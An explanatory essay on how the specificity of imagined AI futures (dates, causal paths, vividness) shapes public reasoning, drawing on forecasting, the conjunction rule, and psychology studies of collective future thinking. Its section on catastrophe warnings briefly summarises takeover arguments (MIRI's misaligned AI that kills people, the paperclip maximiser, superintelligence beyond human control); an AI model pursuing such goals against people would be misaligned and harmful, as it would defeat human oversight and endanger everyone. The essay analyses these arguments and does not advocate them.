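# How the specificity of imagined AI futures affects public reasoning, planning and trust

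## What makes an imagined future specific

An imagined future is specific to the extent that it makes definite claims about what will happen. Some accounts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are only a promise of abundance or a warning of ruin, and describe nothing between the present and the outcome. Others name the year, the kind of company and the order of events. Such detail affects how likely a future seems, how useful it is to people making plans, and how far readers trust its author. Much of the relevant thinking comes from psychology, urban planning, climate science and the study of forecasting, rather than from AI.

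In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes one future at three levels of specificity. The shortest version is a slogan, "Intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp." Another lists possible achievements. He suggests that by 2035 people may have solved high-energy physics, begun to colonise space, made a major advance in materials science and connected brains to computers at high bandwidth. A third version gives a date for each development. Altman writes that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) capable of real cognitive work arrived in 2025, that systems that reach novel insights "will likely" arrive in 2026, and that robots that do tasks in the physical world "may" arrive in 2027.

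It is hard to say what would refute the slogan, since "within grasp" has no time limit. Someone in 2035 could check each item on the list of wonders. The dated sequence can be checked soonest, a year at a time, although "may" makes Altman's 2027 prediction harder to call wrong. This version looks the most specific, but it is only three sentences long and leaves out how agents that write code lead to robots that work with their hands.

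### Five meanings of "specific"

Detail is the number of separate claims an account makes, all of which must hold for the account to be true. The list of wonders has more detail than the slogan because it contains more claims. Precision is how narrow a single claim is, so "2027" is more precise than "the late 2020s". An account can have a lot of one and little of the other. Altman expects the cost of intelligence to converge eventually to "near the cost of electricity", which is a single claim that is fairly precise about the price but gives no date.

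Vividness is how easily an account produces mental images or feelings. Altman's description of the AI industry as building "a brain for the world" gives readers an immediate picture but no idea of the steps involved. His remark that people in the 2030s will still "swim in lakes" is a clearer example of vividness without specificity, because it is easy to picture but consistent with almost any future in which people survive.

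A causal path is the set of stated steps that lead from the present to the outcome. The same essay gives a good example, in which people make the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way. Those robots then dig and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories that make more robots. The new robots build chip plants and data centres, and progress speeds up. A reader can dispute any of these steps, such as whether robots could run a mine. But Altman gives no year, saying only that robots that build other robots "aren't that far off".

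A prediction can also give a date without a story. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a dated story of the next few years, starts from the fact that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. "Within five years" is only a deadline. Strictly, a date is just precision about time, but it deserves its own name because, unlike the other four features, it fixes when a reader can check the prediction.

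Someone who asks a writer to "be more specific" might want a number, a mechanism or a scene, and the writer can supply a lot of one while leaving out the others.

### Forecasts, scenarios, visions and plans

Accounts of the future differ in the kind of commitment they make as well as in how much they commit to. Leuphana University's teaching sheet *Keyterm sheet Visioning* summarises the usual distinction, in which scenarios describe a possible future, forecasts a probable one and visions a desirable one. Plans are a fourth type, and each of the four can go wrong in its own way.

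A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a stated or implied probability. According to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)'s *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a projection becomes a forecast when someone calls it "most likely". If a forecaster says that an event is certain and it does not happen, the forecast was wrong. If the forecaster gives a probability instead, a single outcome shows much less about whether the forecast was accurate. When a forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred events, about seventy should happen, and it takes a record of that kind to show that the 70% was too high or too low. A forecast that only implies a probability, as in "2027 may see", can hardly be scored, because "may" could mean 5% or 60%.

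A scenario is a connected account of one way events could go, not necessarily the most likely one. According to Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, the word comes from the theatre. Herman Kahn, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, adopted it after Hollywood had switched to "screenplay", reportedly because he liked its emphasis on making a story over making a forecast. To find out what the word means now, Spaniol and Rowland searched the scenario-planning literature back to 1967, found 405 statements of the form "a scenario is" or "scenarios are", and counted the words in the 77 that were definitions. "Possible" appears 26 times, "plausible" 19 and "story" 18. Neither "probable" nor "likely" is among the 26 most common terms. This is partly because most of the literature they collected comes from a school of planning that treats plausibility as the test of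 rigour, while other schools do work with probable or preferred futures. But the IPCC (2007) also describes scenarios as alternative images of the future "without ascribed likelihoods".

A scenario can be sound even if it never happens. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, contains five AI futures, from a slowdown to a rapid take-off. It labels them "not predictions" and does not assess how likely they are. Any of them would be wrong if its parts contradicted each other or if some step in it could not occur. The set would fail if events took a course that none of the five had helped anyone prepare for. That failure would be hard to detect, so scenario writers are much harder to prove wrong than forecasters.

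A vision is an account of a future offered as something to aim for. It can be as bare as "a world without hunger", the example in Sustainability Methods' *Visioning & Backcasting*, and it need not include any way of getting there. That vision would not be mistaken if the world stayed hungry, but visions can have other faults. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Wiek & Iwaniec (2014)*, summarises ten criteria that the sustainability researchers Wiek and Iwaniec collected for judging visions. By these criteria, a vision is flawed if its goals are incompatible with one another, if neither theory nor pilot projects support it, or if the community meant to share it doesn't want it. The criteria also include tangible, detailed goals, because a vision can be too vague to guide anyone.

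Hopkins and Zapata (2007), in *Engaging the future*, a book on urban planning, define plans as information about intentions and actions, set against expectations about things the planner does not control. A plan is therefore a conditional claim that if certain people take certain actions, and the rest of the world behaves roughly as expected, a certain result should follow. The plan is wrong if they take those actions and the result does not follow, or if they could never have taken them, and it remains untested if nobody tries.

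Real documents mix forecasts, scenarios, visions and plans. In Altman's essay, the dated sentences are forecasts and the "brain for the world" is a vision. The essay also contains a short plan: first solve alignment (getting AI systems to act on what people really want), then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Superintelligence here means AI much more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Some authors label the mixture. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a plan in the form of a dated story, and describes itself as "a recommendation, not a prediction". The Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents a pair of hopeful scenarios for 2035 as neither predictions nor endorsements, but the institute also worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to turn key milestones into questions that people could forecast with their reputations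 at stake.

A future that its author both expects and wants is an awkward mixture of forecast and vision. Planners sometimes call this a normative forecast. Hopkins and Zapata consider it one of their profession's ambiguities, since experts normally produce the forecast and the public is supposed to produce the vision. The difficulty is greater when the forecaster can also bring that future about.

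### Plausibility and probability

Plausibility is how coherent a story is, while probability is how likely it is to be true. Scenario planners deliberately separate the two. Spaniol and Rowland quote the planner Kees van der Heijden, for whom scenarios come from "causal rather than probabilistic thinking". Adding detail can make a story more plausible but less probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) point out in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that a lawyer who guesses at a motive makes the case against the defendant more coherent, yet "such additions can only lower probability".

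The reason is the conjunction rule. For any two claims A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Let A be "robots run most factories by 2040" and B be "a single company makes those robots". Every possible world in which both are true is also a world in which A is true, so the pair cannot be more probable than A alone. For the same reason, it cannot be more probable than B alone. Tversky and Kahneman stress that this rule holds whether or not the two claims are independent. Adding B to A leaves the probability unchanged if B is certain to be true whenever A is, and lowers it otherwise.

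To find out how much a detail costs, write the probability as a product:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If a story has ten independent steps, each 90% likely, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With five such steps the chance is about 59%, and with twenty it is about 12%.

Steps in a causal story are seldom independent, and usually each step makes the next more likely. If each of ten steps has a 90% probability given that all the earlier ones have happened, multiplying is correct, and the whole story is still 35% likely. But if 90% is the probability of each step considered by itself, multiplying is a mistake. The steps might all happen or all fail together, which would make the story 90% likely. Or their failures might never overlap, in which case one step always fails and the story never comes true. A critic who multiplies ten standalone probabilities to get a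 tiny result has assumed that the steps are independent, perhaps without noticing.

The rule applies directly to all five meanings of "specific" except vividness. Adding a claim or a causal step, narrowing a number, or moving a deadline earlier can only lower the probability of the whole account or leave it unchanged. For example, anything that happens by 2027 also happens by 2030, so the earlier deadline can't be more probable. Rewriting a sentence so that readers can picture it doesn't lower the account's probability if the new wording adds no claims, but in practice it nearly always adds a few.

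### One story and the whole class

Detailed futures can be worth considering even when each one is improbable. Suppose someone writes twenty stories in which advanced AI leads to catastrophe. Each has a 1% probability, and no two can both come true. A reader would be right to consider any one of them very unlikely, but the probability that one of the twenty happens is 20 × 1%, or 20%. The probability of catastrophe in general is higher still if it could also happen in ways that nobody wrote down. The same calculation works for twenty good futures.

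Adding the probabilities like this works only if no two of the stories can both come true. If the twenty were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 18%, and if they were all the same story in different words, it would be 1%. The scenarios from the Government Office for Science are explicitly not mutually exclusive, since the real future may combine parts of several or move from one to another. Even if they came with probabilities, nobody could simply add them up.

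Read as a plan, the ten-step story has a 35% chance of success and a 65% chance of failure. The plan has a 10% chance of failing at the first step, a 9% chance of getting past the first and failing at the second, about an 8% chance of failing at the third, and so on down to about 4% at the tenth. Each of these ways of failing is less likely than success, but together they are nearly twice as likely. Tversky and Kahneman warn of this when they call scenarios a misleading instrument for judging probability. Thinking in stories favours an outcome reached by a string of likely steps, such as a plan that works, over an outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as a plan that fails.

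There is therefore little reason to dismiss a kind of outcome because one detailed version of it is improbable, or to expect it because the story about it is good. People who read about AI mostly read stories, which raises three questions. The first is whether bad futures are described in more detail than good ones and, if so, whether this is because of the futures themselves or the people imagining them. The second is how added detail affects people's plans and their judgements of likelihood. The third is when committing to particulars makes readers trust an author more or less.

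## Whether bad AI futures are described in more detail than good ones

Even if more stories show AI going badly than going well, and public writing about AI is gloomy overall, the typical bad future may be no more specific than the typical good one. Evidence about the number and tone of these stories is easy to find, but hardly anyone has measured how specific they are.

### The case for an asymmetry

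The argument that bad AI futures are described in more detail than good ones usually starts with films. In *The Terminator*, an AI called Skynet starts a nuclear war. In *The Matrix*, machines farm humans for power, and in *Ex Machina* a robot escapes by playing on a man's sympathy. *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his operating system, has no catastrophe but isn't cheerful either. It is hard to name an equally famous film in which advanced AI arrives and life gets better. Screenwriters have a reason not to write one, since a plot needs something to go wrong.

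Films like these are specific mainly in that they are vivid. Someone who has seen *The Terminator* can picture the ruined city and the metal skeletons, but may remember only a few lines of dialogue about how a defence computer came to start the war. The films may well have made bad AI futures easier to picture than good ones, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone has worked out the bad futures in more detail.

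In an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, Rudolf and Florence see a similar imbalance among people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing great harm. Early members of that movement talked about colonising the universe, but Rudolf and Florence write that hopes for AI have "paradoxically shrunk" as the technology has drawn nearer. People who think extinction is likely concentrate on avoiding it, and people who work on policy keep quiet about the stranger benefits so as not to look weird. Progress in AI has also drawn attention away from grand visions and towards concrete technical research. Rudolf and Florence don't count what people in the field have written, so this is an impression, though a plausible one.

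They wrote the essay to fill the gap. It presents a hopeful future as a list of benefits, arranged by theme and running from the near to the remote. AI files tax returns and sends back unwanted parcels, and later does the washing-up. It matches people to jobs by having the applicant's AI negotiate with the employer's. Everyone gets an expert adviser and a private tutor, science speeds up, and eventually medicine can cure every disease. Some items are quite concrete. For instance, two countries in a dispute could simulate a war, find out who would win, and strike a deal without fighting.

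But none of these benefits has a date, and nobody in particular brings them about. To describe what people would do all day if they didn't have to work, Rudolf and Florence use scenes from the past and present: French salons, the pastimes of the Victorian upper class, the Burning Man festival, and rich company founders around San Francisco. They make a great many claims but don't connect them in a story.

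### What studies of AI narratives have measured

Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts American commentary on AI by valence (how good or bad the speaker thinks AI is), effectiveness (how capable the speaker thinks it is) and trajectory (how fast the speaker expects it to improve and spread). Morris identifies four common narratives, called Hype, Doom, Denial and Normalcy. People who tell the Hype and Doom narratives both expect powerful AI soon, but the first group expects it to do enormous good and the second fears disaster. Denial and Normalcy cover views of AI as weaker or slower to improve and spread.

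Morris's examples show that people do describe good AI futures. The Hype category includes Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei (who heads the AI company Anthropic) and essays by the investors Vinod Khosla and Marc Andreessen. It also includes Elon Musk's prediction that work and money will become irrelevant within about a decade. Several hopeful accounts are also fairly specific about time, including Altman's year-by-year sequence, the Foresight Institute's two scenarios for 2035 and the dated plan in *AI 2040*.

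Morris chose these examples to illustrate a scheme rather than drawing a sample, so they can't show how common each narrative is. None of the three scales measures specificity. Morris also doesn't compare how detailed Hype and Doom are, though they would be a natural pair because they agree on how powerful AI will be and how fast it will come.

Other researchers have looked closely at a few texts instead. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* celebrates growth and treats regulation as an obstacle. The third text is a statement of research philosophy by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on the harm AI does now to marginalised groups. Oldenburg and Papyshev asked what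 future each text describes, who wins and loses in it, what part technology plays, and how much control people have.

They did not ask how much detail each text gives, but the passages they quote suggest that none gives much. Andreessen writes that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology". MIRI warns of an AI that will be "able to destroy us". DAIR's researchers "dare to imagine better futures" and want to create them with the communities concerned. Manifestos tend to lack detail whatever their tone, so these three can hardly settle whether good or bad futures are described more vaguely.

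Oldenburg and Papyshev describe two studies with larger samples, but both report how people frame AI rather than how much detail they give. In one, Bakiner analysed 302 responses to the draft of the European Union's AI Act and found that groups of respondents had different, often conflicting, ideas of what AI is and how far law can steer it. In the other, Bareis and Katzenbach examined policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which present AI as inevitable and disruptive.

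No content analysis of AI news, fiction or commentary seems to have scored good and bad futures for specificity. The scoring would be fairly easy, since a coder could count the dates, named actors and stated causal steps in each account. Choosing the sample would be harder, because a fair comparison needs good and bad futures of the same genre and length. For example, a novel about a catastrophe will contain more detail than a chief executive's blog post about abundance simply because the novel is longer.

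### Whether warnings of catastrophe are vague

Many critics make the opposite complaint, that people who warn of AI catastrophe never say how it would happen. This is true of one of the best-known warnings, a single sentence signed by many scientists and entrepreneurs in 2023 and quoted by Morris. It said that the world should treat the danger of human extinction through AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", but gave no date, probability or mechanism. Morris suggests that some signatories may have meant only that the risk was above zero, possibly over a very long time, whereas headlines implied that experts thought extinction might be near. People with different views can easily sign a statement with so little detail, and readers can easily assume a date that the signatories never gave.

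MIRI's text, as Oldenburg and Papyshev quote it, is somewhat more detailed. It holds that an AI whose aims differ from people's would have reasons to disempower and kill them. But it says only that the AI would do so "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations", which covers nearly every way it could happen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "paperclip maximiser", a superintelligent AI that destroys humanity while turning the planet's resources into paperclips, is far more vivid. But it doesn't explain how the AI comes to control the world's mines and factories.

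Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, has long answered this complaint with chess. A beginner who sits down against a grandmaster can be almost certain of losing without being able to predict a single move. (A beginner who could predict the grandmaster's moves could play them too.) Chess ratings even allow the beginner to put a number on it. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

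1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A gap of 800 points gives 0.99, and nobody needs to know the opening to work that out. Any particular sequence of moves is wildly unlikely, but nearly all the likely ones end with the beginner losing.

The reply does show that the warning need not specify exact moves. Whether it supports the warning depends on several things that are fixed in chess but disputed for AI. A chess rating summarises a long record of games, but there is no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence. In chess, one player's win is the other's loss, but it is an open question whether an AI's aims would conflict with people's at all. Chess players also start with equal pieces. A strong club player has a real chance against a grandmaster who starts without a queen, and people might likewise start with large advantages over an AI,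 such as control of its hardware and electricity.

Someone who warns of catastrophe can reasonably decline to describe the AI's moves, but still has to explain specifically why the AI would be an opponent and why people's head start wouldn't be enough. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares concentrate on roughly these questions in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Morris summarises it, they argue through thought experiments that superintelligent systems would develop their own goals, could defeat people in pursuing them, and would be too complex for people to control. Readers may think any of these claims is false, but each is specific enough to argue about, unlike the 2023 sentence.

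### Outcomes and paths

Descriptions of good and bad AI futures may be specific about different things. "Everyone dies" is close to a complete description of an outcome, because it leaves no institutions to design or daily life to fill in. A writer who wants to add detail has to describe the path to that outcome or what people go through on the way. A good future leaves billions of people alive, and a writer could describe their work, families and politics indefinitely without explaining how they got there.

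Morris's criticism of Hype fits this idea, because most of it concerns missing steps between a capable AI and the benefits people expect from it. AI may identify promising drugs quickly, but the drugs still need clinical trials and regulatory approval. COVID-19 vaccines did not end the pandemic by themselves, because many people could not get them and others refused them. Abundance for everyone would also require a way to distribute it, and Morris sees no sign that the United States government has serious near-term plans to do so.

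There are many exceptions to the pattern of describing good futures as outcomes and bad ones as paths. Altman's robots that build more robots are a causal path to a good future. Rudolf and Florence describe another, a loop in which wealth pays for energy, energy runs more AIs, the AIs have ideas, and the ideas create wealth. The paperclip maximiser and the 2023 sentence are bad futures with hardly any path. The pattern also fits extinction much better than other bad outcomes. A lasting AI-backed dictatorship, for example, leaves as much daily life to describe as a utopia does. The division between outcomes and paths is therefore a reasonable guess, based on a handful of texts that were not chosen to test it.

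### What people expect for their country

Psychologists have come closer to a proper test, but in studies of collective future thinking rather than AI. Collective future thinking means imagining events in the future of a group, such as one's country.

*Staying positive in a dystopian future* (Shrikanth, Szpunar and Szpunar, 2018) reports five experiments in which 691 North Americans listed what they were excited and worried about, for themselves and for their country, over the next week, the next year and the next five to ten years. In both Canada and the United States, people tended to think of good things for themselves and bad things for their country. *Implicit intertemporal trajectories in cognitive representations of the self and nation* (Yamashiro, Liu and Zhang, 2022) later reported the same pessimism about the nation in Britain.

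These results concern quantity, but a person who lists six worries and four hopes may have described the hopes more fully, so specificity has to be measured separately. Topcu and Hirst (2020) did this in *Remembering a Nation's Past to Imagine Its Future*. In their first experiment, 56 Americans recalled 15 events from the previous 50 years of their country's history and imagined 15 from the next 50. Coders scored each event from 1 to 3 for specificity. "The economy will continue to recover" scores 1 because it has no clear beginning or end. A NASA trip to Mars scores 2 because it has a beginning and an end but lasts longer than a day. The election of the first female president in 2020 scores 3 because it happens at a particular time and place and within a day.

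In the first experiment, past events averaged 2.56 for specificity and future events averaged 1.97. In the second, Topcu and Hirst asked 147 people to list ten past and ten future events, leaving out the most common answers from the first experiment, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Moon landing. The averages were 2.62 for the past and 2.25 for the future. In both experiments, people described their country's future less specifically than its past, even though the instructions asked for specific events and as much detail as possible.

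People also rated imagined future events more positively than remembered past events, but close to neutral on average. On a scale from −3 (negative) to +3 (positive), future events averaged 0.04 in the first experiment and 0.06 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. Past events averaged −0.72 and −0.64. In the first experiment, people gave the top rating to 22% of their future events and the bottom rating to another 22%.

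Topcu and Hirst did not report whether the good future events were more or less specific than the bad ones, which is the comparison that matters here. In their second experiment, people who thought that they personally would have more influence over the country's future described future events less specifically (r = −0.31) and more positively (r = 0.27). This is very weak evidence that hopeful people are vaguer, because the two correlations are compatible with any correlation between specificity and positivity from nearly −1 up to about 0.83, and the first experiment found no link between influence and specificity. Answering the question directly may not require a new experiment, because Topcu and Hirst have made their data public, and every event in their study has both a specificity score and a rating from good to bad.

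Topcu and Hirst's study also bears on the difference between specificity and vividness. Participants rated how clearly they could see, hear and place each event. For future events, these ratings correlated weakly with specificity in the first experiment (r = 0.30), but not significantly in the second (r = −0.14). Topcu and Hirst explain the difference with the example of the Louisiana Purchase, the United States' 1803 purchase of a huge territory from France, which many Americans can date but few can picture.

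### Why the experiments disagree

Shrikanth and colleagues found Americans pessimistic about their country, while Topcu and Hirst found them neutral. Time pressure is one possible explanation. Shrikanth and colleagues asked people to list as many events as possible in a few minutes, which favours whatever comes to mind first, while Topcu and Hirst asked for 15 events. If bad events come to mind faster but people can think of good ones with some effort, a fixed quota would produce more good ones.

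Later results don't fit this very well. Yao, Multhaup and Salter (2025), in *Valence-based biases in collective temporal thought*, gave 862 Americans only four minutes to list events in their country's future, and still found no bias toward positive or negative events. In experiments by Peña and Rajaram, students had five minutes to list their hopes and another five to list their worries, but still listed more worries. They wrote only about five or six items per list, so they had nearly a minute for each.

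The wording of the question explains more. Yao and colleagues tabulate four earlier studies that found Western participants negative about their nation's future. All four asked separately for good things and bad things, usually in terms of what people were "excited" and "worried" about. Topcu and Hirst asked for events and had people rate them afterwards, as did Yao and colleagues, and Americans in both studies were neutral. *What lies ahead of us* (Mert, Hou and Wang, 2022) is an exception. It also had people imagine events and then rate them, but its American and Turkish participants were still negative.

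The wording of the question might matter because people can worry about things they consider unlikely, such as a nuclear war. They may list these when asked what worries them, but give something closer to a forecast when asked what is going to happen. If so, a long list of worries shows that people can think of many ways for things to go wrong, not necessarily that they expect any of them.

Before their analysis, Yao and colleagues discarded answers too vague to count as events, such as "peace". That rule is reasonable, but if hopes tend to be vaguer than worries, it will remove more hopes. Counting the hopes and worries among the discarded answers would be a rough test of whether hopes are vaguer.

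### China and the United States

Chinese participants did not show this pessimism. *People from the U.S. and China think about their personal and collective future* (Deng, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2023) found that Americans were negative about their country's future and Chinese participants were neutral. Yao and colleagues, who surveyed 686 Chinese participants in August and September 2022, found a more positive outlook. About 90% of the future events these participants listed were positive, compared with roughly half for the Americans.

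People asked about both their own future and their country's may feel that they ought to sound patriotic, which could bias such results. To avoid this, Wang, Mert and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese anticipate their country's future to be as bright as their personal future*, asked each participant about only one of the two. They collected data in 2020 from 226 students at Peking University and 220 other adults. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, the students rated events in China over the next week at 4.83 on average and events 10 to 15 years away at 5.67. The other adults' averages were 5.22 and 5.79. Neither group rated the national future differently from the personal one.

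Wang and colleagues also told participants to imagine one-time events at a particular time and place and to describe them in as much detail as they could. The researchers did not score the answers for specificity. Still, people who had to name specific events named mostly good ones, so asking for specific events does not always lead people to imagine bad ones.

Researchers have not settled why the countries differ. They have suggested strong national identity, satisfaction with the state of the country and more positive news coverage in China. Yao and colleagues also tested whether a greater tolerance of contradiction led Chinese participants to see more events as neither good nor bad. The Chinese participants scored higher on a questionnaire about this tolerance, but higher scores were not associated with seeing more events as neutral.

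### Whether examples can change the pattern

If Americans list more worries because bad news is fresh in their minds, reading positive examples first should make their lists less negative. Peña and Rajaram (2025) tested this in *Do Emotional and Social Primers Change the Pessimism in Collective Future Thinking?* with students at Stony Brook University in New York State. Before making their own lists, students spent two minutes reading and rating ten examples of possible events in the United States. The positive examples included a fall in suicide rates and the end of all wars, the negative ones included food shortages and more natural disasters, and the neutral ones included a new series of an old television comedy.

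In the largest of the four experiments, 498 students listed more worries than hopes on average, whichever examples they saw. They averaged 6.46 worries and 5.44 hopes after positive examples, 5.54 and 4.80 after neutral ones, and 6.23 and 4.93 after negative ones. The gap differed between groups by no more than chance would explain. In an earlier experiment with only 32 students per group, the gap narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.094) after positive examples from an unnamed source, but it was clear when Peña and Rajaram attributed the positive examples to fellow students.

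Peña and Rajaram take this as evidence against the idea that worries predominate because the news makes them easy to recall. They lean towards the explanation that people have little direct experience of national events and so rely on a shared script, which treats war and conflict as a normal part of a nation's life. Their result fits this second explanation better, but two minutes with ten short phrases is very little exposure compared with years of news. They suggest that news reports, or repeated good news, might work where single examples failed, and they cite a 2023 conference poster by Mert and Wang on the role of news events. They also point out that constant bad news could itself create the script, in which case the two explanations are hard to separate.

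Peña and Rajaram's supplementary material contains the closest thing to a direct comparison of detail in hopes and worries, a count of the words in each answer. The students had more worries than hopes, but the two were about the same length. In the largest experiment, worries averaged 4.36 words and hopes 4.24. Across all the experiments in the series, the averages stayed between 4.1 and 4.8 words, and in one experiment the hopes were slightly longer. Word count is a crude measure of detail, since a short answer like "food shortage" can still be specific. But if people had much more to say about each thing they feared than about each thing they hoped for, some of that difference should have appeared in the word counts.

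### How far this applies to AI

People seem to draw partly on their country's past when they imagine its future. In both of Topcu and Hirst's experiments, those who remembered more specific events also imagined more specific ones (r = 0.32 and 0.33). Advanced AI has no comparable past, so people imagining its future have to borrow from elsewhere, as Rudolf and Florence borrowed their scenes of leisure from salons and festivals. People might draw on the history of other technologies, but for most the most accessible source is fiction, which mostly depicts bad AI futures. This could make the difference in vividness between bad and good futures larger for AI than for nations, although nobody has tested this experimentally.

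A few words that a student writes in five minutes for a psychology study also tell us little about how people who write about AI futures choose what to include. These writers have months to think and thousands of words to use, and they can expect hostile readers. They can look things up and revise, so their first ideas matter less. They may also have a reason to describe one kind of future in more detail, for instance because a company wants customers or a campaigner wants a law.

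The finding about wording probably applies best to AI. Pollsters who ask people what worries them and what excites them about AI are using the same kind of question that makes Americans look pessimistic about their country. They might get a more balanced list by asking what people think will happen.

If bad AI futures do turn out to be more detailed than good ones in English, the same might not be true of Chinese ones. Most of the best-known AI futures in English come from American authors writing largely for American readers, and Morris notes that attitudes to AI in China are quite different from those in the United States.

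## Why good futures are hard to describe convincingly

Even a writer with months to work and a sympathetic audience may find a good future harder to describe convincingly than a bad one. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks the problem is how utopias sound when described in detail. Others think it is how much people disagree about the good life, or how many things have to go right at once for a good future. These last two explanations are about people and the world rather than the writing, so they are incomplete without an account of how disagreement or low odds make a description unconvincing.

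### Dull, homogeneous and alien

Karnofsky, in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, argues that a vastly better world tends to sound dull, homogeneous and alien when a writer describes it in detail. It would contain less conflict and hardship, but people get much of their satisfaction from overcoming hardship, and friendship and humour often depend on some kind of conflict. A writer who describes daily life also has to choose a particular way of living, which will appeal to only a fraction of readers. If everyone in the book lives that way, it sounds compulsory. Readers also value many things about their own lives that they couldn't easily name, so a very different world seems to have something missing. A writer can avoid these problems by promising only freedom and choice, but then readers have nothing to picture.

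Karnofsky's main example is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel about a planned community, which he discusses using an encyclopedia summary. Members work about four hours a day, can choose a new workplace each morning, and spend the rest of their time on music, chess or tennis. Each of these sounds like an improvement on most people's lives, yet Karnofsky pictures fake smiles and half-hearted tennis. The summary then gets more specific. Members raise children together, treat free affection as normal and saying thank you as taboo, and follow a code of self-control with help from counsellors. By this point Karnofsky finds the description almost indistinguishable from *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel about a society kept content through conditioning and drugs.

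The example is not clear-cut, because the later details are also less appealing. Learning that counsellors supervise people's behaviour gives readers a reason to dislike the community, however briefly Skinner describes the rest. If the summary had added that members often leave and come back, the extra detail might have made the community sound better. Some readers liked it as it was, and a group of them founded Twin Oaks, a commune in Virginia, on the novel's model in 1967. But only a small number of people have ever wanted to live there, which fits Karnofsky's point about particular ways of life.

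Karnofsky also tried to measure the problem by asking several hundred people, through an online survey service, to rate descriptions of utopia on a five-point scale. Some descriptions came from existing writings and some he wrote himself. None averaged as high as 4. In the one that scored best, people can do whatever they want as long as they don't interfere with anyone else's life. They can buy and sell anything and choose their children's education, and technology has made everyone rich enough to afford what they want. Its top score surprised Karnofsky because the respondents were overwhelmingly left-wing. A government-centred utopia he had also written "performed horribly".

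The winning description gives very little detail about how people live, as one would expect if Karnofsky is right about detail. But it also guarantees that everyone feels happy and fulfilled and has strong friendships, which makes it hard to rate poorly. That guarantee can't be the whole explanation, since a version that left out happiness, wealth and fulfilment still came third. The low scores overall are harder to interpret without knowing how people would rate a one-paragraph description of the present. Karnofsky suspects that today's world would have sounded like a horrible dystopia to most people a thousand years ago, although it is probably much better than theirs. If so, a poor rating is weak evidence about whether a future would be good to live in.

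### Happiness by contrast

George Orwell had made the complaint about dullness decades earlier, in a 1943 essay for the socialist weekly *Tribune* published under the name John Freeman. He thought people cannot describe happiness, and perhaps cannot imagine it, except by contrast. The Cratchits in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* are convincingly happy because they have enough to eat for once and Christmas comes only once a year. A utopia is permanent, so the contrast wears off. Orwell compared people who invent utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache.

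His examples are mostly of good writers failing. Jonathan Swift savages human society in the early parts of *Gulliver's Travels*, but the rational horses he admires are dreary. Preachers have frightened congregations "almost out of their skins" with Hell, but fall back on words like "bliss" to describe Heaven.

But if endless happiness stops being convincing without contrast, the endless torment of Hell should too. Perhaps readers supply the contrast by comparing Hell with their own fairly comfortable lives. Readers with hard lives could do the same for Heaven, though, and Orwell half accepts this when he says that overworked people imagined Heaven as endless rest. On this version of his theory, whether a utopia convinces depends on who is reading. A description of warm houses and short working days might enthral people who lack them, even if it bores those who have them.

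Orwell also noticed that everyone wants to abolish the evils H. G. Wells abolishes in his utopias, such as war, dirt and overwork, but hardly anyone wants to live in the result. Karnofsky found a similar pattern in the survey reported in *Visualizing Utopia*. The statements "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" each averaged 4.5 or higher, but no complete utopia reached 4.

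Part of the trouble may be the traditional format, in which a resident shows a visitor round and explains how everything works. *The Low Bar* (2024) discusses a recent novel with a different format, *Everything for Everyone* by M. E. O'Brien and Eman Abdelhadi, which consists of invented interviews, set in the 2070s, with people who lived through the founding of a commune in New York. The interviewees have very different lives, and the crises around them keep getting worse. Such a book has plenty of conflict and variety, however detailed it is. But it may not make readers want to live in the commune, and a future with that many crises may not still count as the good outcome.

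### Disagreement about the good life

The argument from disagreement runs as follows.

1. People agree more about what would be terrible than about what would be best.
2. Each detail of a good future settles some question on which people disagree.
3. Someone who dislikes one important detail may reject the whole future.
4. A good future therefore tends to lose supporters as it gets more specific, while people go on agreeing that a catastrophe would be bad however much detail it contains.

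Suppose 80% of people would accept each of five details, and their opinions on the five are independent. Then only about 33% (0.8^5) would accept all five. Support for all five would stay at 80% if the same fifth of the population objected every time, and would fall to zero if a different fifth objected to each detail.

*Visualizing Utopia* seems to support the argument, since single properties scored higher than whole worlds. But the three high-scoring properties Karnofsky quotes are all the absence of something bad. A fairer test would add a few details at a time to one description, including positive ones such as how people spend the afternoon, and see whether the ratings fell.

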